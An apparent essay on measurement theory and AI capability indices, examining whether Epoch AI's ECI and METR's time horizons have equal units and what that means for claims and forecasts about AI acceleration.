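Weight has equal units because anyone can press two lumps of clay together and check that their weights add up, but nobody can combine two people's abilities this way. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) recounts that the physicist Norman Campbell regarded such addition as fundamental to measurement, which seemed to rule out measuring psychological attributes. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced additive conjoint measurement, which got around this problem.

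The best argument that order can yield equal units comes from the theory of conjoint measurement, which applies when two factors together determine an outcome, as a model's ability and a benchmark's easiness determine a score. If some order-preserving rescaling turns every score into the sum of ability and easiness, and certain technical conditions hold, then both factors lie on interval scales with a common unit. Whether such a rescaling exists can be tested using only the order of the scores, without assuming a logistic curve.

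The test is called double cancellation. Take three models, A, B and C, and three benchmarks, X, Y and Z. Suppose A scores higher on Y than B does on X, and B scores higher on Z than C does on Y. If the rescaled scores are sums, then

A + Y > B + X

B + Z > C + Y

Adding the two lines and cancelling B and Y leaves A + Z > C + X, so A must also score higher on Z than C does on X. The invented scores below fail this test.

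| | X (hardest) | Y | Z (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| C (strongest) | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The models come in the same order on every benchmark, and the benchmarks come in the same order for every model. Even so, the nine percentages can't be respaced, keeping their order, so that each is the sum of a model term and a benchmark term. A scores higher on Y (30%) than B does on X (25%), and B scores higher on Z (75%) than C does on Y (70%). If the respaced scores were such sums, A would have to score higher on Z than C does on X, but A scores 45% and C scores 55%.

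*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans Representation Layer* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that double cancellation doesn't follow from the theory's other axioms, so analysts have to test it or assume it.

Perline and colleagues tested double cancellation on two sets of data. The first covered 490 released American prisoners, with nine yes-or-no items such as employment and previous convictions. The second came from an intelligence test taken by Danish military recruits, which Rasch had considered a satisfactory fit. In the more demanding version of the test, 24% of the testable cases in the prisoners' data violated double cancellation, as did 11% in the recruits' data. Earlier experiments had produced between 0.2% and 2.6%. Chance probably accounts for some of the violations, since a few of the groups contained only about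 ten people, and the method gives no significance level. Even so, the prisoners' data had passed the usual overall test of fit for the Rasch model. A good overall fit, including the ECI's good average fit, therefore doesn't establish that scores are additive.

One of their results does favour the logistic curve. They used a program to search for the order-preserving transformation that made the scores most nearly additive. The abilities it produced correlated at 0.997 and 0.990 with those from the Rasch model. These correlations are high, but the correlation between C and e^C is almost as high.

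The psychologist Joel Michell objects that the field has mostly skipped such tests. He considers it a hypothesis, which evidence could refute, that an ability has the structure of a quantity like length. He argues that psychometricians build this hypothesis into their models and then report interval scores as though they had discovered the intervals.

The objection also applies to AI indices. Apparently no one has published a test of double cancellation on AI benchmark results. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the type of scale depends on which axioms hold, and the example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model.

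The ECI as a whole would probably fail an even simpler condition. In an additive structure, if one model scores higher on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, every model must. By Epoch AI's estimates, a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but a model at 140 should score 24% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. No rescaling of the scores can undo this reversal, so additive conjoint measurement can't justify the ECI's units if the ECI's slopes are right.

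Analysts could still run the test on a group of benchmarks with similar slopes. Each check needs only six scores, from three models and three benchmarks. Complete sets may be hard to find, because Ho and colleagues' data includes scores for only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) comes closest to testing scale type on AI models. It measures the difficulty of test items by how many bits a reference language model needs to describe them. If the resulting abilities form a ratio scale, changing the reference model should only multiply them by a constant. The paper compared the abilities of twelve language models under three reference models. Abilities under different reference models had correlations of at least 0.985, and those under one reference model were about 1.46 times those under another. The paper presents this only as an empirical check on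 the possibility of a ratio scale.

The check doesn't show whether the units are equal steps. If one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, their squares are also proportional, with a factor of about 2.1. The agreement between reference models would therefore be the same whether the true measure was the reported ability, its square or its square root.

### Straight lines against other quantities

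The capability numbers of Ho and colleagues track the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They also rise in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues put neither quantity into their formula, so these patterns could be a sign that the formula's units are naturally spaced. Scientists often prefer a scale on which a law takes a simple form.

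A straight line, however, shows only that two scales agree with each other. The conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 30 for o1-mini and 181 for GPT-5. Measured in minutes, o1-mini is 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 53% on the index. Both percentages come from the same fitted line, so the fit is no reason to treat either one as the true share of the gain in capability.

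The straight lines are also less surprising than they look. Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve partly because earlier work had found that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped path as compute increases. If scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, then using the same S-curve to infer capability from scores produces a straight line. METR also fits a logistic curve, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of D and the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C. This shared curve may explain part of the agreement between the two measures.

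The slope of the line against compute also varies. Ho and colleagues estimated it within three families of Meta's Llama models. Ten times as much compute added about 0.41 units of capability in the first family and 0.46 in Llama 2, but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. We can't tell from the scores alone whether extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, as someone who trusted the index would conclude, or whether a unit of the index was worth more in that family's range, as someone who took the logarithm of compute as the true measure could conclude.

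### Football numbers

Another argument is that the type of scale doesn't matter as long as the calculations are useful. The classic version is a parable in Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A professor teaches that test scores are only ordinal and must not be added, but secretly averages them. After retiring, the professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the first-year team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low.

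A statistician calculates that the numbers in the machine had an average of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the team's numbers average 50.3. With 1,600 draws, the difference of 4 is ten times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The professor protests that nobody can do arithmetic with mere labels, and the statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

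Critics of Stevens's rules have cited the story ever since. Edward Bennett objected the following year, in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, that arithmetic on labels gives "very precise, but precisely meaningless, information" about the things labelled. Bennett is right about the players, but he doesn't explain why the statistician's conclusion was sensible.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that the statistician's test supported a conclusion about the machine but revealed nothing about how the players differed. Someone had apparently biased the machine towards low numbers, and the average measures this bias on an interval scale. For example, drawing equally from two machines gives an average exactly halfway between theirs. They also point out that Lord's 1954 follow-up was more cautious than the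 parable. To reach an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is at best ordinal, Lord recommended methods that don't depend on the choice of scale.

The same distinction applies to AI indices. Arithmetic on the published numbers can show that the ECI rose twice as fast this year, but Lord's argument doesn't support concluding that the models' capability also rose twice as fast.

Treating index units as equal steps can be useful for forecasting the index itself. Anyone can later check a prediction of next year's highest ECI score against the score Epoch AI publishes. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the record scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's. Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on Epoch AI calculating the index in a comparable way. A forecaster can also try several ways of spacing the scores and keep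 the one that has predicted best, without believing that its units are equal amounts of capability.

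## Is AI progress linear, exponential or speeding up?

People arguing about the pace of AI often cite two charts. One plots the record ECI score against time. The records have stayed close to a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other chart plots the time horizon of the best models, in minutes or hours. It bends upwards ever more steeply, which suggests that progress is accelerating rapidly rather than holding steady as the ECI chart suggests.

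In *General capability*, the essay that likened ECI scores to IQ, Lewis (2026) argues that the two charts are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". A short calculation supports this.

### One trend on two axes

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores of reasoning models, using data from September 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. By its rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five points, so a linear rise in scores implies exponential growth in the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 130 days and grows sevenfold each year. This roughly matches the doubling time of 131 days that METR (2026) found for models released since 2023 when it re-estimated its time horizons in January. For models released since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days.

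Whether a trend is linear or exponential therefore depends on what its vertical axis measures. Describing capability itself in either way also requires a reason to believe that equal numbers of points, or of hours, represent equal amounts of capability.

The two measures agree so well partly because METR calculates the horizon with the same logistic curve that Epoch uses. For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the form

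chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR gives every model the same tasks, so the share a model completes nearly determines its horizon. Suppose the collection has ten tasks that take a person between one and two minutes, ten that take between two and four, and so on. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve shifts by one doubling of task length, and the model completes about ten more tasks. Equal gains in the raw score then correspond to multiplying the horizon by the same factor.

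The real figures come close to this pattern. Epoch AI lists horizons and average task scores for 33 models, including these six:

| Model | Average task score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 48% | 19 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 56% | 39 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 65% | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 70% | 137 minutes |
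| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 75% | 289 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the score roughly doubled while the horizon grew 54-fold. The score rose about seven percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. Among the weakest models, from GPT-2 at 10% to Qwen2-72B at 30%, it rose only about three and a half points per doubling.

### Are minutes a measure of capability?

Lewis uses two consecutive versions of one model to test the idea that minutes are the right unit and that capability itself is growing exponentially. By the estimate Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if minutes measured capability, this single version change would have added more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

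The estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to place such a strong model precisely. At the bottom of the interval, the step would be only 25 minutes. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The step is also smaller when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Lewis then puts it at about 40% of everything before.

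Better data would not remove the difficulty, though, because any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in each doubling than in its whole history up to then. The step from Opus 4.1, at 114 minutes, to Opus 4.5 likewise added more minutes than all earlier progress. If the horizon doubles every 130 days and each minute counts as an equal amount of capability, then every 130 days bring more progress than all the years before them.

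A defender of minutes could accept this and argue that usefulness grows in proportion to task length. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth twice as much. Lewis takes this argument seriously but finds the connection loose. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, and the gain came with many caveats.

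Comparisons between people also give reason to doubt that minutes measure capability in equal steps. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do the same tasks, which came from maintaining METR's code. Much of that gap presumably reflects familiarity with the code, and few would say that the engineers were ten times as capable. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to the person's ability. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability than the horizon itself, and the exponential curve partly reflects how long hard tasks take people. Lewis adds that the figures are consistent with using either the horizon or its logarithm as the measure of capability. A precise unit, whether minutes or pretraining loss, therefore doesn't settle whether progress is linear or exponential.

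Money has equal units too, and some analysts prefer it as a measure of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue appears to be growing faster than exponentially. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40 to 190. It grows 3.6-fold and then 4.8-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

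### Epoch AI's evidence for a speed-up

Whether progress is speeding up is a narrower matter than whether it is linear or exponential, and Epoch AI has studied it three times.

Epoch AI's earliest analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. To reach back that far, Epoch relaxed its usual rules and included older models with fewer benchmark results. The data contained 17 record scores. Epoch fitted two straight segments that had to meet at a single date, trying 5,000 dates and keeping the one with the smallest squared errors. The best date was 8 April 2024. Records rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

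Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch also compared them on AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The two segments scored better on both. Epoch then randomly resampled the records 2,000 times, and the two segments did better on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. A separate resampling gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

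The earlier slope is the less certain of the two. Epoch warns that some scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, which held the record in early 2022, runs from 94 to 127. That range is wider than the record's rise from then to GPT-4.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the questions in WeirdML. The curves ranged from a single straight line, through quadratic and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch judged each curve by its forecasts, fitting it to the early data, measuring its error over the following six months, then adding one more observation and repeating the process.

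On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, instead of a single line for all models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The results held when Epoch prepared the data in other ways, such as using only the main numbered releases, or filling in values between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

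WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch cautions that the three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

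By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough new records to update the result. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, with a slope of 14 points a year, and another to ten record-setting models without reasoning, with a slope of 6 points a year. The update also helps explain why the earliest analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning models came out. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other, and if both lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024. When the real change is a jump followed by a steeper climb, a method that forces two segments to meet will therefore tend to place the break too early.

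### What taking the logarithm presupposes

Before testing time horizons for acceleration, Epoch took their logarithm, "to put progress on an approximately linear scale". On that scale, a constant doubling time counts as steady progress, and only a shorter one counts as a speed-up. A test on raw minutes would have found acceleration almost regardless of what happened in 2024, because a horizon with a constant doubling time gains more minutes with each doubling.

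The logged test supports the claim that the horizon, measured in hours, began to double more quickly. That claim doesn't depend on any view about the units of capability. To conclude that capability sped up, one has to assume that going from one minute to two is as much progress as going from ten hours to twenty. This is more believable than treating each minute as an equal step, for the reasons Lewis gives, but it is still an assumption. Someone who thought each doubling represented less progress than the one before could accept all of Epoch's figures and still deny that capability had accelerated.

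### Respacing the record scores

The break-even unit ratio shows how much the ECI result depends on equal units. For slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 it is 0.54, so the speed-up disappears if points in the later range represent, on average, 54% as much progress as points in the earlier range. Epoch's range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio gives break-even ratios from 0.77 to 0.32. Epoch's range accounts for chance variation in the data, but not for uncertainty about whether the points are equal steps.

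The drop to 54% compares two periods that cover different parts of the scale. The records ran from 104 to about 127 before the break and up to 154 after it. If each point were worth about 2.6% less than the one below it, refitting the 17 records would show no change of pace.

The table below shows both of Epoch's comparisons under the two rescalings used earlier, which replace the capability C of Ho and colleagues with e^C (convex) or −e^(−C) (concave). Twenty ECI points equal 0.84 units of C, so each ECI point is worth 4.3% more than the one below it on the convex scale and 4.1% less on the concave scale. Both rescalings keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The refits use the same models, release dates and straight-line methods as Epoch's, and keep its break at 8 April 2024.

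| Yearly gain in the record | Published ECI | Convex | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| After April 2024 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| Slope ratio | 1.9 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Models without reasoning | 6.4 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Reasoning models | 14.2 | 22.0 | 9.2 |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

On the convex scale, progress became about five times as fast. On the concave scale, progress slowed by about a third after April 2024, and reasoning models improved at almost the same rate as the models before them. All three scales rank the models identically and fit the benchmark results equally well.

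A straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the reasoning models' records on the published scale, 94% on the convex scale and 96% on the concave one. Epoch's published scale therefore fits a straight line slightly better than the other two, which is convenient for forecasting but doesn't mean its units are equal.

Some of Epoch's findings don't depend on the spacing between scores. The reasoning model o1-mini came out in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model matched its score until GPT-4.5 did five and a half months later. But on the concave scale, the trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are almost parallel, about ten months apart. Reasoning therefore appears to have caused a single large jump without changing the underlying pace of progress, whereas on the published scale it also appears to have caused a lasting increase in pace.

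A sharp break would also remain after any smooth rescaling, but these data can't show that the break was sharp. The earliest analysis compared a two-segment fit only with a single straight line, and Epoch noted that it had not tried smooth exponential growth. The April report did test smooth curves, and some fit nearly as well.

Forecasting success does not settle the issue either. In Epoch's tests, a bent trend predicted future ECI scores better than a single straight line. Steady progress on the concave scale is consistent with this result, because it becomes an upward bend when converted back to ECI points.

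### Do newer benchmarks stretch the upper part of the scale?

Lewis gives a reason to think that later ECI points are worth less than earlier ones. From 2024 onwards, developers and researchers released many new benchmarks, most of them about mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills that reasoning models are best at. The ECI's measure of general capability may have shifted towards those skills just as models began to improve in them. Models would then have gained points faster even if their average progress over a fixed range of skills had continued at the same rate.

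When scores on a benchmark climb quickly from one model to the next, the models may have improved a great deal, or the benchmark may be steep, meaning that a small gain in capability raises scores a lot. Epoch's procedure divides the rise between these two explanations by assuming that the curves relating capability to score have the same basic shape on every benchmark. Where that assumption fails, the procedure can count some of a benchmark's steepness as improvement in the models and stretch that part of the capability scale.

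Lewis reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in Epoch's fit, and about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch uses to hold the slopes down. If the upper part of the index were stretched by a factor of 1.5, the true speed-up would be 1.24 rather than 1.85. A stretch of 2 would make it 0.93, a slight slowdown. These figures only illustrate how large a stretch would be needed to shrink or remove the speed-up. The fit has already assigned the steepness that Lewis measured to the benchmarks, so it doesn't distort the models' scores, and nobody knows how much additional steepness does.

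WeirdML fits the explanation, since it is a single, fairly shallow benchmark and showed no acceleration. But Epoch's explanation, that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, accounts for the lack of acceleration equally well. Lewis also thinks that the mathematics index bends less than the ECI, as it should if the mathematics tests differ less in steepness, but admits that this may be wishful thinking and calls the whole case far from conclusive.

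Epoch is confident that the ECI tracks a single underlying factor. Its best evidence is that different benchmarks rank the same models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks that had enough models in common. Benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, agreed no better (median correlation 0.68) than benchmarks of different types (0.79). This counts against a strong tilt towards mathematics and programming, because if those fields were pulling away from the rest, tests within them should agree more with each other than with other tests. Epoch also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks and the ECI, but this is weaker evidence because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

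But rank correlations depend only on order. They would be the same if each point above 130 were worth half as much as each point below. Adding the older models to the data hardly changed the rankings (the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th place to 102nd), but that result also concerns only order. Epoch has good evidence that the models can be ranked on a common scale, but this evidence doesn't show whether the scale's units are equal.

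A more direct test would fit one index to benchmarks from before 2024 and another to those published since, then compare them on the models that both sets of benchmarks can distinguish. Lewis's explanation would gain support if these models were much further apart on the newer index, relative to the gap between two weaker models used as anchors on both. There may be too few such models for a firm answer, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on older tests.

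### Do the ECI and time horizon confirm each other?

Epoch noted in its earliest analysis that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, becoming 40% faster from October on a logarithmic scale. Agreement on the year between measures from two organisations would normally be strong evidence of an acceleration, but its strength here depends on how independent the measures are.

The ECI and METR's measure overlap a good deal. Both follow the same companies' models, and METR's results are now among the ECI's inputs. The mathematics index in the April report draws on benchmarks that the ECI also uses. All four measures in that report get their spacing from a logistic curve. If that curve misrepresents the size of gains for the strongest models, it may do so in similar ways on all four.

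Lewis proposes a more specific shared flaw. METR's collection combines several sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps of software work, and most of the others are longer projects in which a model has to get many steps right in a row. Small differences in reliability grow over a long sequence. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time, while one at 98% does so 67% of the time. The longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply than the short ones, and steady improvement could look like a speed-up once models reached them. Lewis suspects the same distortion in the ECI.

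Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result suggests that the two sets of tasks don't belong on a single curve.

The timing fits the explanation less well. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 already had an average task score of 36% in March 2023, so it was past the easiest quarter a year before the supposed acceleration. The best score then rose by 12 percentage points in the 15 months to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 27 points in the next 17 months, to Claude Opus 4.5. The rate roughly doubled, from about 9 points a year to 19, with all of the scores above the join. Models don't finish with the short tasks at one exact score, so the join may have contributed something, but it is unlikely to explain the doubling by itself.

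The choice of tasks affects the measured pace. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. For tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five of 31 and used estimates for the rest, so even the hours at the top of the scale are partly guesswork.

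The agreement between the ECI and time horizon is therefore good evidence that models began passing harder programming and mathematics tests faster in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that capability itself accelerated, because the two measures share most of the assumptions a sceptic would question.

### The scores of late 2026

When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, the debate moved on to whether progress was speeding up a second time. Projected to November, Epoch's September trend line gives a record of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it, and at the top of the interval. Since Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, the record had risen at a rate of 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend.

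Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point". It also comes from a newer edition of the index than the trend line does, which can affect the comparison. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, three points below the figure Bogaart and colleagues report. Lee also calculated separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, so Astra's lead over the previous record depends on the mix of tests.

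A similar debate took place in the spring, after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Todd judged that it was too early to tell, but thought the jump was more likely due to chance or an unusually large training run than to a lasting acceleration. Scores alone can't identify the cause of a jump, so finding out whether AI is already speeding up its own development requires evidence from inside the companies, such as the evidence examined in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Record scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

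The spacing also affects this second speed-up. A straight line through the reasoning models' records up to June 2026, extended to Fable 5.2's release date, reaches the equivalent of about 164 ECI points when fitted on the convex scale and about 180 on the concave one. Fable 5.2 scored 174, far ahead of the convex trend and somewhat behind the concave one.

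## Can an index trend tell us when AI will reach a given level?

A forecast of the index itself doesn't need equal units, because it can be checked against the score Epoch AI eventually publishes. But many forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do a certain thing. They might decide that a model with an ECI score of 190 could replace a company's programmers, then read off when the trend line reaches that score. Since no model has reached 190, they also have to assume that 190 is the right score for that ability and that the trend keeps its shape over a stretch of the scale with no data. Whether the trend keeps its shape depends on how the scores are spaced.

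### Three dates from the same scores

Suppose the best score on an index is 130 in year 0, 145 in year 1 and 160 in year 2. The table shows when the best score would reach 190 if the latest yearly change repeated every year, with the change measured on each of three scales. All three scales put the scores in the same order.

| | Index score x | 2^((x − 130)/15) | ln(x − 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 130 | 1 | 2.71 |
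| Year 1 | 145 | 2 | 3.40 |
| Year 2 | 160 | 4 | 3.81 |
| Latest yearly change | 15 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Target | 190 | 16 | 4.32 |
| Distance left after year 2 | 30 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Target reached in | year 4 | year 8 | year 3.3 |

A short formula accounts for the differences. Let u_recent be the average worth of a point over the range that the index covered in the latest year, and u_ahead the average worth of a point between the current score and the target. Then

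waiting time = (points left ÷ points per year) × (u_ahead ÷ u_recent)

On the index's own scale, a point ahead is worth the same as a recent one, so the wait is 30 ÷ 15 = 2 years. On the exponential scale, a point ahead is worth three times as much as a recent one, so the wait is six years. On the logarithmic scale, it is worth 0.63 times as much, so the wait is about 1.3 years. The break-even ratio for a past speed-up compares two ranges that models have already crossed, but u_ahead describes scores that no model has reached.

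Respacing doesn't change a forecast if the forecaster respaces the scores and the trend line in the same way. The index's straight line becomes an exponential curve in the third column's units, and it still reaches the target in year 4. The dates in the table differ because each column assumes a constant speed on a different scale. Equal units would not guarantee a constant speed either, just as a car can slow down even though every kilometre is the same length.

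The three columns predict index scores of 175, 169 and 182.5 for year 3, so the next published score would probably fit one of them better than the others. We would still know little about the range from that score to 190.

### A projection to October 2028

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to record scores from 2023 onwards and found a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extended by three years, the line reaches about 4.4 in October 2028. On the public index's scale, that is a rise of 13 points a year to about 192. They call the forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend. Growth in computing power might slow, or AI might speed up its own development.

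The slope hardly depends on which benchmarks go into the index. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median slope was 0.54 and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of years matters more. Including the sparse data on pre-2023 models lowered the slope to 0.42 and the projected score to 3.8, or about 177.

The choice of scale matters even more. Each line in the table below starts at about 152 points in October 2025 and initially rises at 13 points a year. Its speed then stays constant on the published scale, the convex scale (e^C) or the concave scale (−e^(−C)).

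| Scale with constant speed | Forecast for November 2026 | Date of a score of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 167 | October 2028 |
| Convex | 164 | mid-2033 |
| Concave | 174 | April 2027 |

Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November 2026 matches the concave forecast, although the comparison is rough because the record comes from a later edition of the index. But the same forecast gives an absurd result nine months later, an infinite score in August 2027. This happens because −e^(−C) stays below zero however large C becomes, while a line that rises at a constant speed reaches zero after 22 months.

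The published scale is also least certain at the high levels the projection extends to. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. The older benchmarks will help little at 192, where the formula predicts scores of 98% on WeirdML and nearly 100% on ARC-AGI. The size of a point in that range will depend largely on tests that no model does well on yet, or that nobody has written.

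### What would such a score mean?

One of the two ways Ho and colleagues interpret their projection is to compare it with a familiar improvement. The projected gain equals about three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but they admit that this leaves it unclear which tasks such a model could do.

The other is to convert the score into a time horizon, which gives 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula produces this figure at a score of 4.5 if a week is counted as 168 hours, which makes it about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. At a score of 4.4, the formula gives 48 working weeks, so an increase of about two ECI points lengthens the horizon by almost half. The formula also has to hold far beyond the data used to fit it, since 17 full weeks is over a thousand times GPT-5's measured horizon.

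Putting people on the same scale as models gives future scores a clearer meaning. In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single score for each test-taker wasn't enough, because most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. So they used four scales: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests.

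The researchers extended the previous 18 months' trend on the first three scales in a straight line. By this forecast, the best models would reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028. In agentic capabilities, the best models were passing skilled generalists when the researchers wrote, and would pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. In scientific knowledge, the models had already passed every human group, though the researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than an ability to do science.

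Changing the spacing of an index's units can't reverse the result where a model has already passed a group of people. The future dates depend on how far above the best models the researchers placed each human group, and the evidence for those distances is thin, since only 6% of the possible scores exist. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, which sets the order of the groups but not the gaps between them. Even so, four of their ten runs settled on another solution that explained the scores equally well. In that solution, models are about to overtake every human group on agentic capabilities but still trail average people in fluid intelligence.

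### Halfway to AGI

A percentage score is defined relative to a target. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives a weight of 10% to each of ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Still missing |
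|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 3 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 4 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 7 |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 43 |

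The two models came out 29 months apart, so the total rose by about one percentage point a month. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% around January 2029. If each ability instead continues at its own rate until it reaches 10%, the total levels off at 77%, short of AGI. This is because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models, and together they make up 23 of the 43 missing points.

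The units of this score come from its equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose those weights to favour breadth. That is reasonable for a definition, but equal weights don't make ten points of memory storage as easy to gain as ten points of mathematics. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that a little over half of the work is done.

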